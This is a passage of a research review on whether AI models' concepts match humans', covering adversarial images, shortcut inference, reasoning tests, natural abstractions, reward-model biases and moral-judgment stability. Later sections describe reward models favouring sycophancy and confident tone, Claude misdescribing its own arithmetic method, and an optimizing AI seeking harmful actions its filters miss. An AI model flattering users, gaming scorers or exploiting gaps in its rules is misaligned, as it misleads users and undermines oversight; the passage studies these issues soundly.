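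*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that a better encoder helps more than extra reasoning. It used perturbed pictures from a 2023 study of Google's chatbot Bard. In one test, a vision-language model described each picture and Claude classified it from the description. When an ordinary model wrote the descriptions, letting Claude think for up to 16,000 tokens made it no more robust. This isn't surprising, because a description of the wrong object may not contain any clue to the right one. When an adversarially trained model wrote the descriptions, a classifier using little reasoning did better than o1 did using maximum reasoning on the pictures themselves.

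This result fits the front-end reply, because better visual information led to better answers without any change to the language model's concepts. But the perturbations came from an older study of a different system, so the test doesn't show how well the adversarially trained models would resist perturbations designed for them.

Adversarial training also has a drawback. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, switching from the basic method to the better one raised an ordinary vision transformer's error rate by 39 percentage points, but an adversarially trained network's by only 10. However, the adversarially trained network got 39.7% of the pictures wrong even with the basic method. Its error rate was nearly the same for the weakest perturbations and several stronger ones, so it would probably have made many of these mistakes on the original pictures. Reznik and colleagues found that adversarially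 trained classifiers can still disagree with people about pictures that are less like ordinary photographs.

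## Shortcuts in language models' inferences

If models fail on manipulated pictures mostly because their image encoders are weak, the language models behind those encoders may still have ordinary concepts. Text tests this more directly, because a language model receives the same words that a person reads. Sharing a concept also means drawing similar inferences. Since 2019, researchers have found many cases in which language models reach the right conclusion by a method that fails on slightly unusual sentences.

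### The doctor and the actor

A common test gives a network two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that networks were passing this test by comparing words. In one of their items, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". The actor paid the doctor, so the premise doesn't imply the hypothesis. But every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, so a network that treats shared words as a sign of implication will get this item wrong.

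That rule usually works in MNLI, a standard training collection, where 2,158 sentence pairs support it and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues therefore generated 30,000 new pairs, called HANS, in which it works exactly half the time. HANS also covers two narrower rules. Under the first, a premise implies any unbroken string of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise implies any complete clause inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

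BERT, the best of the four networks, scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was right at least 95% of the time when the rules gave the right answer, but no more than 16% of the time when they didn't. Guessing would give 50%. All four networks scored 0% on passive sentences like the one about the doctor.

Crowd workers also found HANS hard and got 76% right, while three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers scored about equally well whether the right answer was "implied" (75%) or "not implied" (77%), so these rules probably didn't cause their mistakes.

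Adding 30,000 similar examples to BERT's training raised its score to 100%, though it hadn't necessarily learned who paid whom. In one run, the added passives all had hypotheses that followed from them, and BERT got 0% on passives whose hypotheses didn't follow. In another run, the added passives all had hypotheses that didn't follow, and BERT got 0% on those whose hypotheses did. In each run, it seems to have learned to give the same answer for all passives. Other tests suggested that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so, like the networks that recognized birds only on the right background, it may have had the information without using it.

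### Where newer models stand

Later models do much better on HANS. The table shows accuracy on the pairs for which each rule gives the wrong answer. The figures for the two later models come from *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which tested them on a sample of HANS without giving them any examples.

| Model | Shared words | Unbroken string | Complete clause |
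|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on the whole of HANS and a newly trained BERT scored 52%.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested more recent models by deleting every noun. The premise about the doctor would become "The was paid by the". They calculated how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. Guessing on MNLI gives 33% accuracy, so a model that falls from 90% to 70% has kept (70 − 33)/(90 − 33), or 65%. The systems that answered without reasoning first all kept between 36% and 72% on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a collection that people wrote to fool models.

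The models might have memorized MNLI, which is old and widely copied. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from Wikipedia text written after September 1, 2026. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its known cues to the right answer, such as the word "not" in contradictions. When the researchers deleted the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models they tested this way kept more of their performance on the other pairs.

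Current models use these cues but don't depend on them. When the sentences were intact, they were right on 93% to 98% of the pairs without giveaways. A person given only fragments such as "The was paid by the" would also look for a "not". The new pairs were fairly easy, though, and usually only one volunteer had checked each.

Models may also rely on cues even when they have the relevant facts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. The models often contradicted their own numerical knowledge, and three simple biases strongly influenced their choices. This is a failure to use knowledge, and it doesn't suggest that the models have a strange concept of length.

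### Changing what shouldn't matter

Someone who understands a problem should still be able to solve it when irrelevant details change. In 2024, researchers at Apple turned 100 grade-school math problems into templates and varied the names and numbers. According to The Decoder's *Apple AI researchers question OpenAI's claims about o1's reasoning capabilities*, one small model's score ranged from 75% to 90% across versions of the test. Average scores fell by 0.3% to 9.2%, depending on the model.

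Adding an irrelevant clause lowered accuracy far more, from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o. The Apple team concluded that models match patterns instead of reasoning. But someone solving a problem can see a clause as relevant even if its writer didn't. For example, if a question about the cost of some goods mentions that they were on sale for €12 last month, a solver may reasonably wonder which price to use.

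*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reran the experiment in March 2026. The Apple team hadn't released its irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. Adding these reproduced the original drop in accuracy. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant, such as a remark that some of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. On questions with those 117 clauses, accuracy fell by at most 2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

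The rerun presents this as a sign that the original findings no longer describe leading models. However, one of its three models was the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper came out, and its drop disappeared too. So the choice of questions must explain more of the difference than progress does. The filter may also have removed the clauses that confuse language models, because a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous. Giving the 945 questions to people would show whether the same clauses mislead them.

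Some errors caused by irrelevant wording are harder to attribute to ambiguity. Yuan and colleagues added obvious truths such as "and green is not red" to the end of MNLI hypotheses, which doesn't change the right answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. When it was given worked examples and wrote out its steps, it scored 67.3% on the altered sentences, compared with 83.0% on the originals.

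### Defining a concept and applying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that exams designed for people may not reveal a machine's misunderstandings. To test this, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognize examples, write new ones and edit others. Failure rates averaged 55% for recognizing examples, on a scale where 100% means no better than guessing, and 40% for both writing and editing.

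In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes alternate lines, but then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme.

The last step makes the example hard to classify. If the model had an alien concept of rhyme, it should have accepted its own word. It behaved more like someone who writes in a hurry and notices the mistake on rereading, which would be a failure of performance. But people who can explain a rhyme scheme this well seldom need to reread a line to tell whether it rhymes. People who can define a simple concept can usually apply it, whereas these models defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them, so a correct definition is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model.

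### Addition by many partial rules

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it reaches an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that the models they studied do arithmetic with many simple rules rather than a single procedure. Individual units each respond to a pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the probability of the answers that fit. Each rule is too crude to solve a problem alone, but together they account for most of the models' accuracy.

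For 36 + 59, for example, one set of units might favor answers in the low to middle nineties and another might favor answers ending in 5, so that only 95 fits both. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced almost exactly this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Its explanation evidently came from what people write about addition, not from access to its own method.

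The partial rules are more general than a table of memorized sums. The component that combines a 6 and a 9 also became active in texts with no plus sign, such as one where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports more systematic addition in three models, which represented numbers along a spiral and added them by a process similar to turning the hands of a clock.

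None of this settles whether a model has the concept of addition. Millière and Rathkopf would allow a method that no human uses, provided it is general. Partial rules generalize to many new sums, but they can fail when they are too coarse to single out one answer. People also estimate and use memorized facts about single digits, but they can also follow a procedure that works for numbers of any length. A model can often follow the same procedure if it writes out the steps.

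### What a shared error shows

Two reasoners can reach the same right answer by different methods, so their wrong answers are better evidence of how they reason. If a question has one right answer and four equally tempting wrong ones, two reasoners who both get it wrong for unrelated reasons will choose the same wrong answer only a quarter of the time. If they nearly always choose the same one, their errors probably have a common cause. An error that only one of them makes suggests that their methods differ, though it doesn't show whether they have different concepts or apply the same concept differently.

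People make some of the same mistakes that models make on HANS. McCoy and colleagues mention an experiment in which people read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic". Some answered that Jerry had played the violin, although the sentence means only that Jerry played while the violin gathered dust. They joined neighboring words into a plausible clause, as BERT did.

A larger body of evidence concerns *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, someone might argue that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since grass also needs water but isn't a flower. In a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. In *Language Models, Like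 Humans, Show Content Effects on Reasoning Tasks* (2024), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models and people several kinds of logic problems. Both did better when the logical answer was also the believable one.

This similarity may come from the training data. Models learn from text that people wrote, including bad arguments, so a model could reproduce the mistake without having whatever causes it in people.

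The bias also seems to be disappearing from the best models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. The models judged validity correctly 81.7% of the time on average, and six scored above 95%. Their believability score averaged only 56.2%, which the paper interprets as difficulty in judging what is plausible. But the paper reports only enough answers for one per argument in each condition, so both scores apparently come from the same answers. If so, a perfectly logical model would be marked wrong on believability whenever a valid argument had an absurd conclusion. GLM-4.6 scored 99.0% for validity and 52.2% for believability, so a believable conclusion could hardly ever have misled it. It was less humanlike because it was more accurate than people, as with the silhouettes.

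Comparisons can also go wrong by assuming too much about people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reexamined a claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do, and argued that the earlier work had overestimated people and underestimated models. People and the weaker models had particular trouble with the same questions, which invited a reasonable inference beyond the literal meaning.

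### Lawns and pizza

People often infer more than a sentence literally says, and they draw different kinds of inferences from sentences that look alike. They take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to imply that you won't get the money otherwise, but they don't take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to imply that there's no pizza if you aren't hungry.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one item, nobody has mowed the lawn, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€." The question is whether, based on what Mary says, Paul got the money. In another, John isn't hungry, and Mary says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. The question is whether there is pizza.

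More than 88% of people's answers to the lawn questions were "no", and 57% of their answers to the pizza questions were "yes". Most models treated the two kinds of question alike. Twelve, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, used the strict logical meaning of "if", which doesn't determine an answer to either kind when the first half of the sentence is false. Eight others, including Llama 3.3 70B, read every "if" as "only if". As a result, Llama gave the expected answer to 97.2% of the lawn questions but only 16.7% of the pizza questions. Neither a model's language nor its broad type, such as whether it was built for reasoning, predicted its accuracy.

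Morosi and colleagues conclude that models apply a fixed rule where people adjust to context. The difference is real, but calling the models' answers wrong is less convincing. The question asks what is true "based on what Mary says", and "we can't tell" is a defensible reply, though it isn't scored as correct. About four in ten human answers about pizza also differed from the expected one. People use both fixed rules themselves, the strict one in logic classes and "only if" when they make a bargain. The researchers gave no further instructions, so it is unclear whether a model would change its answer if someone asked what Mary probably meant. If it did, the model would have the concept and would only have misjudged what kind of answer was wanted.

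In the math problems with irrelevant clauses, critics faulted models for assuming that a speaker mentions a detail for a reason. Oddly, this is the kind of inference that models failed to make about the pizza.

### Do models only match patterns?

Since 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering. On math and programming problems, developers can reward a model when a program confirms that its answer is correct.

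In June 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models' performance on planning puzzles drops sharply once the puzzles become moderately complex. According to The Decoder, researchers who replicated the study confirmed the drop but disputed Apple's conclusion.

Extended reasoning does bring some of the models' abilities closer to people's. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on a game in which one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players try buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then name the biased one. A perfect player would be right 67.8% of the time, and people were right about 61% of the time. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from misinterpreting the evidence by 10.9 percentage points on average, and several models then interpreted it at least as well as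 people. But it reduced the losses from trying uninformative buttons by only 3.0 points, and every model remained worse than people at choosing which buttons to try.

By late 2026, AI systems had also proved theorems that had been open for decades, with proofs that a computer can check step by step. The claim that models only match patterns is therefore no longer tenable in general if it means that they fail whenever a problem differs much from their training examples. Nobody had written down a proof of these theorems for the models to copy, and a proof checker rejects a step that merely resembles a valid one. The claim can also mean that everything a model does comes from regularities it has learned. The proofs don't refute that version, but we can infer little from it about what models can't do.

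This success may not require humanlike concepts. When a computer checks a formal proof, it checks each step against the official definitions. If a system's concept of a mathematical object differs from the official one in rare cases, any step that depends on the difference will fail, and the system can try something else. Similarly, KataGo's search follows the real rules of Go and can correct its network's mistakes in counting liberties. A finished proof therefore shows that the system's concepts were adequate, at least with the checker's help, but not that the system thinks of the objects as mathematicians do or would find the same proofs natural.

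Drawing the right inferences may be enough to share a mathematical concept, since mathematicians also picture the same object in different ways and agree on what follows from its definition. Differences in everyday concepts are harder to detect. No program can check whether Mary's remark about the pizza implies that there is pizza, so a model's slightly different notion of "if" can go unnoticed.

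### The word "reasoning"

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model which imitates thinking out loud, tests its own steps and corrects them is reasoning. They grant that its reasoning is brittle because it lacks common sense and a grounding in experience. But they think a process can be fundamentally different from human thought without being worse, so people should ask whether it reaches a human level, not whether it is humanlike. They worry that the public underestimates language models when they are called "stochastic parrots".

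Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects that definitions of reasoning require logical and systematic thought. Training rewards a language model for matching the statistics of text, which does not guarantee that the model will respect logic. Højer prefers the word "inference", in the statistical sense of generalizing from data. Longer chains of steps make models more accurate, but Højer attributes this to better statistical inference.

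Højer also proposes a way to measure the shortfall. Take a text x and a version t(x) that preserves its logic, and let κ be the model's probabilities for what comes next. The model respects the logic to within ε if:

distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

If a model answers "valid" with probability 0.9 for one version and 0.7 for the other, and "invalid" the rest of the time, the distance is 0.2. A perfect reasoner would score 0 on every such pair.

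The measure is useful, but it doesn't distinguish models from people. In the 1983 study, people accepted invalid arguments 10% of the time when the conclusion was unbelievable and 71% of the time when it was believable. That is a distance of 0.61, but few people would conclude from it that humans don't reason.

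## From perception to abstract and moral concepts

People who worry about alien concepts mostly aren't worried about pandas. They worry that an AI system's concept of honesty or harm could agree with ours in every ordinary case and then differ when a lot depends on it. The image experiments can't test this directly, so the worry rests on an analogy:

1. Image networks sort ordinary pictures much as people do, but a deliberate search finds pictures that they sort in ways people would not accept.
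2. Language models learn concepts such as "honest" and "harmful" by similar methods.
3. So a search will also find things that these models call honest or harmless and people would not.

Zack M. Davis describes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) how a network that seems to recognize birds may have learned a "squiggly alien set" of images, which includes obvious non-birds and leaves out obvious birds. Such errors can matter even without a human attacker. If an AI system searches an enormous number of possible actions for the one that looks best to it, the search itself can find actions that it wrongly rates as good.

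The claim about images is well supported, but many of the failures look more like faulty detectors than alien concepts, and different training reduces some of them. Davis quotes a 2018 disagreement about how much training can help. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, expected networks to keep squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, regardless of computing power. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, guessed that adversarial training would work if the network and its training data were large enough. Davis tentatively sides with Christiano, mainly because Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations designed on robust networks also change what people see. But Reznik and colleagues later found that robust networks still disagree with people about pictures far from ordinary photographs, which a powerful search could easily reach.

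### Words and pixels

Language models and image models learn by a similar basic method, but from very different material. Tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up, but a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. Replacing a word is visible and may change the meaning, so text has no exact counterpart to an imperceptible perturbation. A program can still try thousands of wordings and keep the one that works best.

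This also makes the usual fix, adversarial training, harder to apply. That method assumes that a slightly altered picture keeps its label. A reader of Davis's post objected that we can't assume a slightly altered situation stays equally good. Adding "not" to a written promise, for example, changes very little of the text but reverses what is promised. The reader added that asking people to judge every case would be slow, and that people's judgments may have similar weaknesses.

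Training data also gives language models an advantage over image classifiers. A classifier gets one label for each photograph and has to infer what the label refers to, whereas a language model learns from a vast amount of writing in which people accuse each other of lying, make excuses and argue about whether white lies count. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that models therefore need concepts such as honesty early in training, before developers try to make them honest. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make early humans care directly about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. Carlsmith adds that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it.

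Mistakes are also harder to identify when a model is applying abstract or moral concepts. Nearly everyone agrees that a panda isn't a gibbon, but people disagree about whether white lies are dishonest. If a model classifies a white lie as not dishonest, it might have an alien concept of dishonesty, or it might have the same concept as the many people who don't consider white lies dishonest.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

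A language model's concepts are more likely to match ours if the world itself favors certain concepts. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details of a thing but keeps what matters for predictions about things far away from it. For example, you can predict where a tree's shadow will fall without knowing the positions of its molecules. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three parts:

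- **Abstractability:** For most physical systems, a summary much simpler than the system contains the information that is relevant far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** People use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** A wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.

If all this is true of trees, a network that learns to predict the world should form something close to our concept of a tree. But some perturbations fool several networks at once, which suggests that networks converge on some faint patterns that people barely use, so agreement between networks doesn't guarantee agreement with us.

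In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that many kinds of systems trained to predict the world would develop a simple internal representation of human values. Wentworth later explained that the estimate was about the things people care about, raised it to at least 85%, and was less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction. The distinction matters because a model could have ordinary concepts of friendship, pain and lying without sharing our sense of how much a friend's feelings should count against telling the truth.

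Wentworth was much less confident that current methods would produce a system that acts on human values, and put the chance at about 10%. Developers train systems on data about what people want, which is only a proxy for what people value. A system may learn to predict the data instead of acting on people's values, even if it also represents those values well.

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems are similar. To share them, systems need similar senses, surroundings, goals, and limits on memory and computation. Harwood imagines two programs that can flip squares on a six-by-six grid between black and white. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other for a black center and a white rim. If neither has enough memory to treat every square separately, one will probably learn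 the category "top half" and the other "rim", although both receive the same grid as input.

Wentworth replied that systems need similar surroundings, but that capable ones don't need similar senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they eventually formed useful concepts of both. Wentworth agreed that a failure to converge under different goals would count against the hypothesis, but only if those goals required general abilities. A narrow program may need only a few of the available abstractions. This is a fair answer to the grid example, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a defender can say that any system with strange concepts isn't capable enough yet.

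*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes the weaker claim that different learners may reach similar concepts because they face similar pressures, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies because both had to swim fast. Such agreement can depend on details of the learner. The post describes a classifier by Fort and colleagues that had to label a picture consistently at several resolutions. Fooling it required changes that people could understand, such as making an elephant green and adding spikes to turn it into a dinosaur. Ordinary classifiers could have learned from the same photographs without acquiring such humanlike categories. The post suggests that a model's concept of goodness might also agree with ours in most respects but diverge from it under strong optimization.

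There may also be no single concept of goodness for models to find. In *Dialogue*, an online exchange from 2026, the AI researcher known as Davidad argues that leading models have learned what it means to be good, rather than just mirroring human values. The other participant thinks that neither people nor models have discovered what goodness is, and that models give contradictory answers when the prompt changes. The two also disagree about the ethics of abortion, which shows how hard it would be to check a model's concept of goodness against an agreed standard. Davidad's confidence comes partly from conversations with language models, which are weak evidence if models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them.

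### Would people fail the same search?

People might have squiggles too. Guo and colleagues found that single sites in the monkey visual cortex were about as sensitive to perturbations as units in robust networks. In an online discussion of the experiment, one reader extended this result to morality. Because the human cortex has much the same structure in the areas for vision, language and abstract planning, the reader estimated that our concepts of "good" and "ethical" are about as robust as our visual concepts of "tree" and "dog". The reader also estimated that a machine could learn moral concepts at least as robust as ours.

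However, similar structure doesn't imply similar robustness. Two copies of ResNet-50 have the same structure, but adversarially training one of them makes it much harder to fool.

The same reader then proposed a gloomier thought experiment, in which a very intelligent machine arranges someone's surroundings to produce the most activity in the parts of their brain that detect virtue. The surroundings would seem extremely virtuous to that person, but probably not to anyone else. If people's concepts can fail in this way too, a machine that searches for whatever we would rate most highly could go wrong even if it had learned a person's concept exactly, because it would reproduce that person's mistakes.

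### How selection finds rare errors

A scorer can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide for choosing the best of many options. Suppose a network rates answers from 0 to 10. It gives 999 answers in 1,000 exactly the rating they deserve, and no answer deserves more than 9. The remaining answer is worthless, but something about its wording earns it a 10. If someone picks the highest-rated of n randomly chosen answers, the chance of getting a worthless one is:

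1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is worthless |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The network's accuracy is 99.9% in every row. Choosing from more answers makes it more likely that at least one of them is badly overrated, and any answer that gets an undeserved 10 beats all the good ones.

Selection does much less harm if the errors are small and spread evenly. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and each rating contains a random error with half the spread of quality itself. The highest-rated of 1,000 answers will on average be about 2.9 standard deviations better than a typical answer, though it will be rated at 3.6. A perfect scorer would have found an answer at 3.2, so the choice is still very good. The danger therefore depends on whether the scorer makes rare, extreme errors. Ordinary image networks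 do, but we don't yet know how often scorers of abstract qualities do.

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have strange concepts, but doubts that this alone makes them unsafe. A classifier with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can correctly sort most photographs, including unusual ones. The same error matters more when someone uses the classifier to create the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith invents the concept "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. An AI system that cared about schmonesty might still be honest in every situation it met. Two honest people can also disagree about odd hypothetical cases and both remain trustworthy.

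Carlsmith therefore prefers to use such concepts as filters. A system would reject dishonest actions, then choose among the rest for other reasons, without looking for the most honest one. If the filter correctly passes half the ordinary answers in the example and wrongly passes all the worthless ones, about 1 in 500 passing answers will be worthless, however many answers there are.

But this figure assumes that whatever chooses among the passing answers doesn't favor the worthless ones. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system pursuing a goal may look for a harmful method that its rules fail to exclude. It would then be searching for the filter's mistakes, just as the program that beat KataGo searched for positions KataGo misjudged. Carlsmith also thinks depending on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives would be extremely dangerous, and hopes that less advanced systems can help find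 an alternative.

### What reward models reward

Reward models provide more direct evidence, because developers already use them to score text and then select for high scores. A reward model is a network trained on human judgments to score another model's outputs. Typically, people compare two answers to the same question, and the network learns scores r₁ and r₂ that predict which answer they will prefer:

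probability of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Developers then train a language model to produce high-scoring answers, or generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes several cues that can raise scores without improving an answer, including extra length, lists, jargon and agreement with the user. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured some of these effects in five reward models. They took questions for which a reward model gave the correct option the highest score, then added the user's suggested answer to the question. The table shows how often each reward model favored the suggested answer.

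| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

These reward models had picked the right answer before the user suggested one, so they didn't simply lack the knowledge. Like the networks that recognized a bird but relied on the background, they gave another cue too much weight. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, followed wrong suggestions slightly more often than right ones, so the suggestions may have confused it rather than made it favor agreement.

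The reward models also penalized expressions of uncertainty. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores rewards a language model for sounding confident even when it should not.

Length had different effects in different reward models. Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer to a math problem with normal and much longer versions of a correct answer. DeBERTa favored the longer correct answers, as expected, but several newer reward models penalized them and sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer. The developers of these newer models had tried to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a similar problem in research from 2025, where two methods of correcting for length lowered overall accuracy and more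 than doubled the failure rate on questions for which people preferred the longer answer.

Fein and colleagues reduced the effects of length and hedging by removing a single direction from the reward model's activity. They couldn't reduce the effect of agreement with the user this way without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. This makes sense if users are often right, because agreement with them is then real but fallible evidence that an answer is correct.

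They also had a reward model choose the best of 64 answers to each of a set of math problems. Removing the length direction cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The bias toward or against length was therefore a minor source of error in this test. But choosing among 64 answers is a small search compared with training a language model on the scores, and the test didn't measure the effect of agreement with the user.

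These results suggest that a model may learn its labels well and still miss the concept its developers intended. Experiments with pandas and gibbons can't show this, because almost everyone accepts the label "panda", so a network that classifies a panda as a gibbon has failed to learn what its labels meant. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that matching the user's beliefs is among the features that best predict which answers people prefer. A reward model that favors flattery may therefore have an accurate concept of "an answer that people like", when its developers wanted "a helpful answer". Its concept would then be a familiar human one with a misleading label.

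Written principles don't automatically fix this. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to choices that the language model Gemma made with guidance from the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, but the reward model gave it a positive weight. Sycophancy was a separate item in the reward model's scoring rubric, so the researchers could penalize it directly. After they did, the model's ratings depended much less on whether users said they liked or disliked a piece of writing, even for kinds of text left out of training.

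### Rewording a moral question

Researchers can also test moral concepts by changing how someone tells a story but not what happened. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) did this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault.

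Small changes to a story, such as removing a sentence or altering the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Verdicts changed about as often (8.3%) when the models judged the unchanged story again, so the models were apparently quite robust to trivial details. Changing the point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts. This was done in two ways, by telling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person but dropping the forum's usual language.

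Some of these changes may not be errors. Someone telling their own story has reasons to leave out unflattering facts, so a sensible judge might trust a third-person account more. The instructions also varied with the narration, which may explain some of the changes. The study doesn't show how often people would change their verdicts after the same rewording.

Changed verdicts are harder to defend when only the instructions differ. Such edits contain no information about who was at fault, so they are more comparable to an irrelevant perturbation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put general directions, 22.5% of verdicts on unaltered stories changed. The rate was 39% for GPT-4.1 and 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking models to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts.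 Models that reasoned at length before answering weren't clearly more stable.

In one story, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea because it made her anxious. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three models switched to blaming him, so they weren't simply flattering the narrator. People also sometimes hear such a statement as defensive. The models were most likely to change their verdicts on stories like this one, where they had first blamed nobody or both people, and least likely when they had first blamed the other person. Many of the changes may therefore reflect close cases rather than a strange concept of blame.

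A model's moral verdicts can be stable without being good. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a language model trained to argue about moral questions and score its own arguments. Reversing the order of the options flipped its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% after. But it also became more likely to accept the user's framing of a problem, from 5.2% of the time to 7.5%.

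The same study tested the model on conflicts told from each side. The model supported whichever person was telling the story in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterward. This test works even though people disagree about morality, because the two verdicts conflict regardless of who was right. But it doesn't show that the model has an alien concept of blame, since a tactful friend who heard each person's account separately might also reassure them both.
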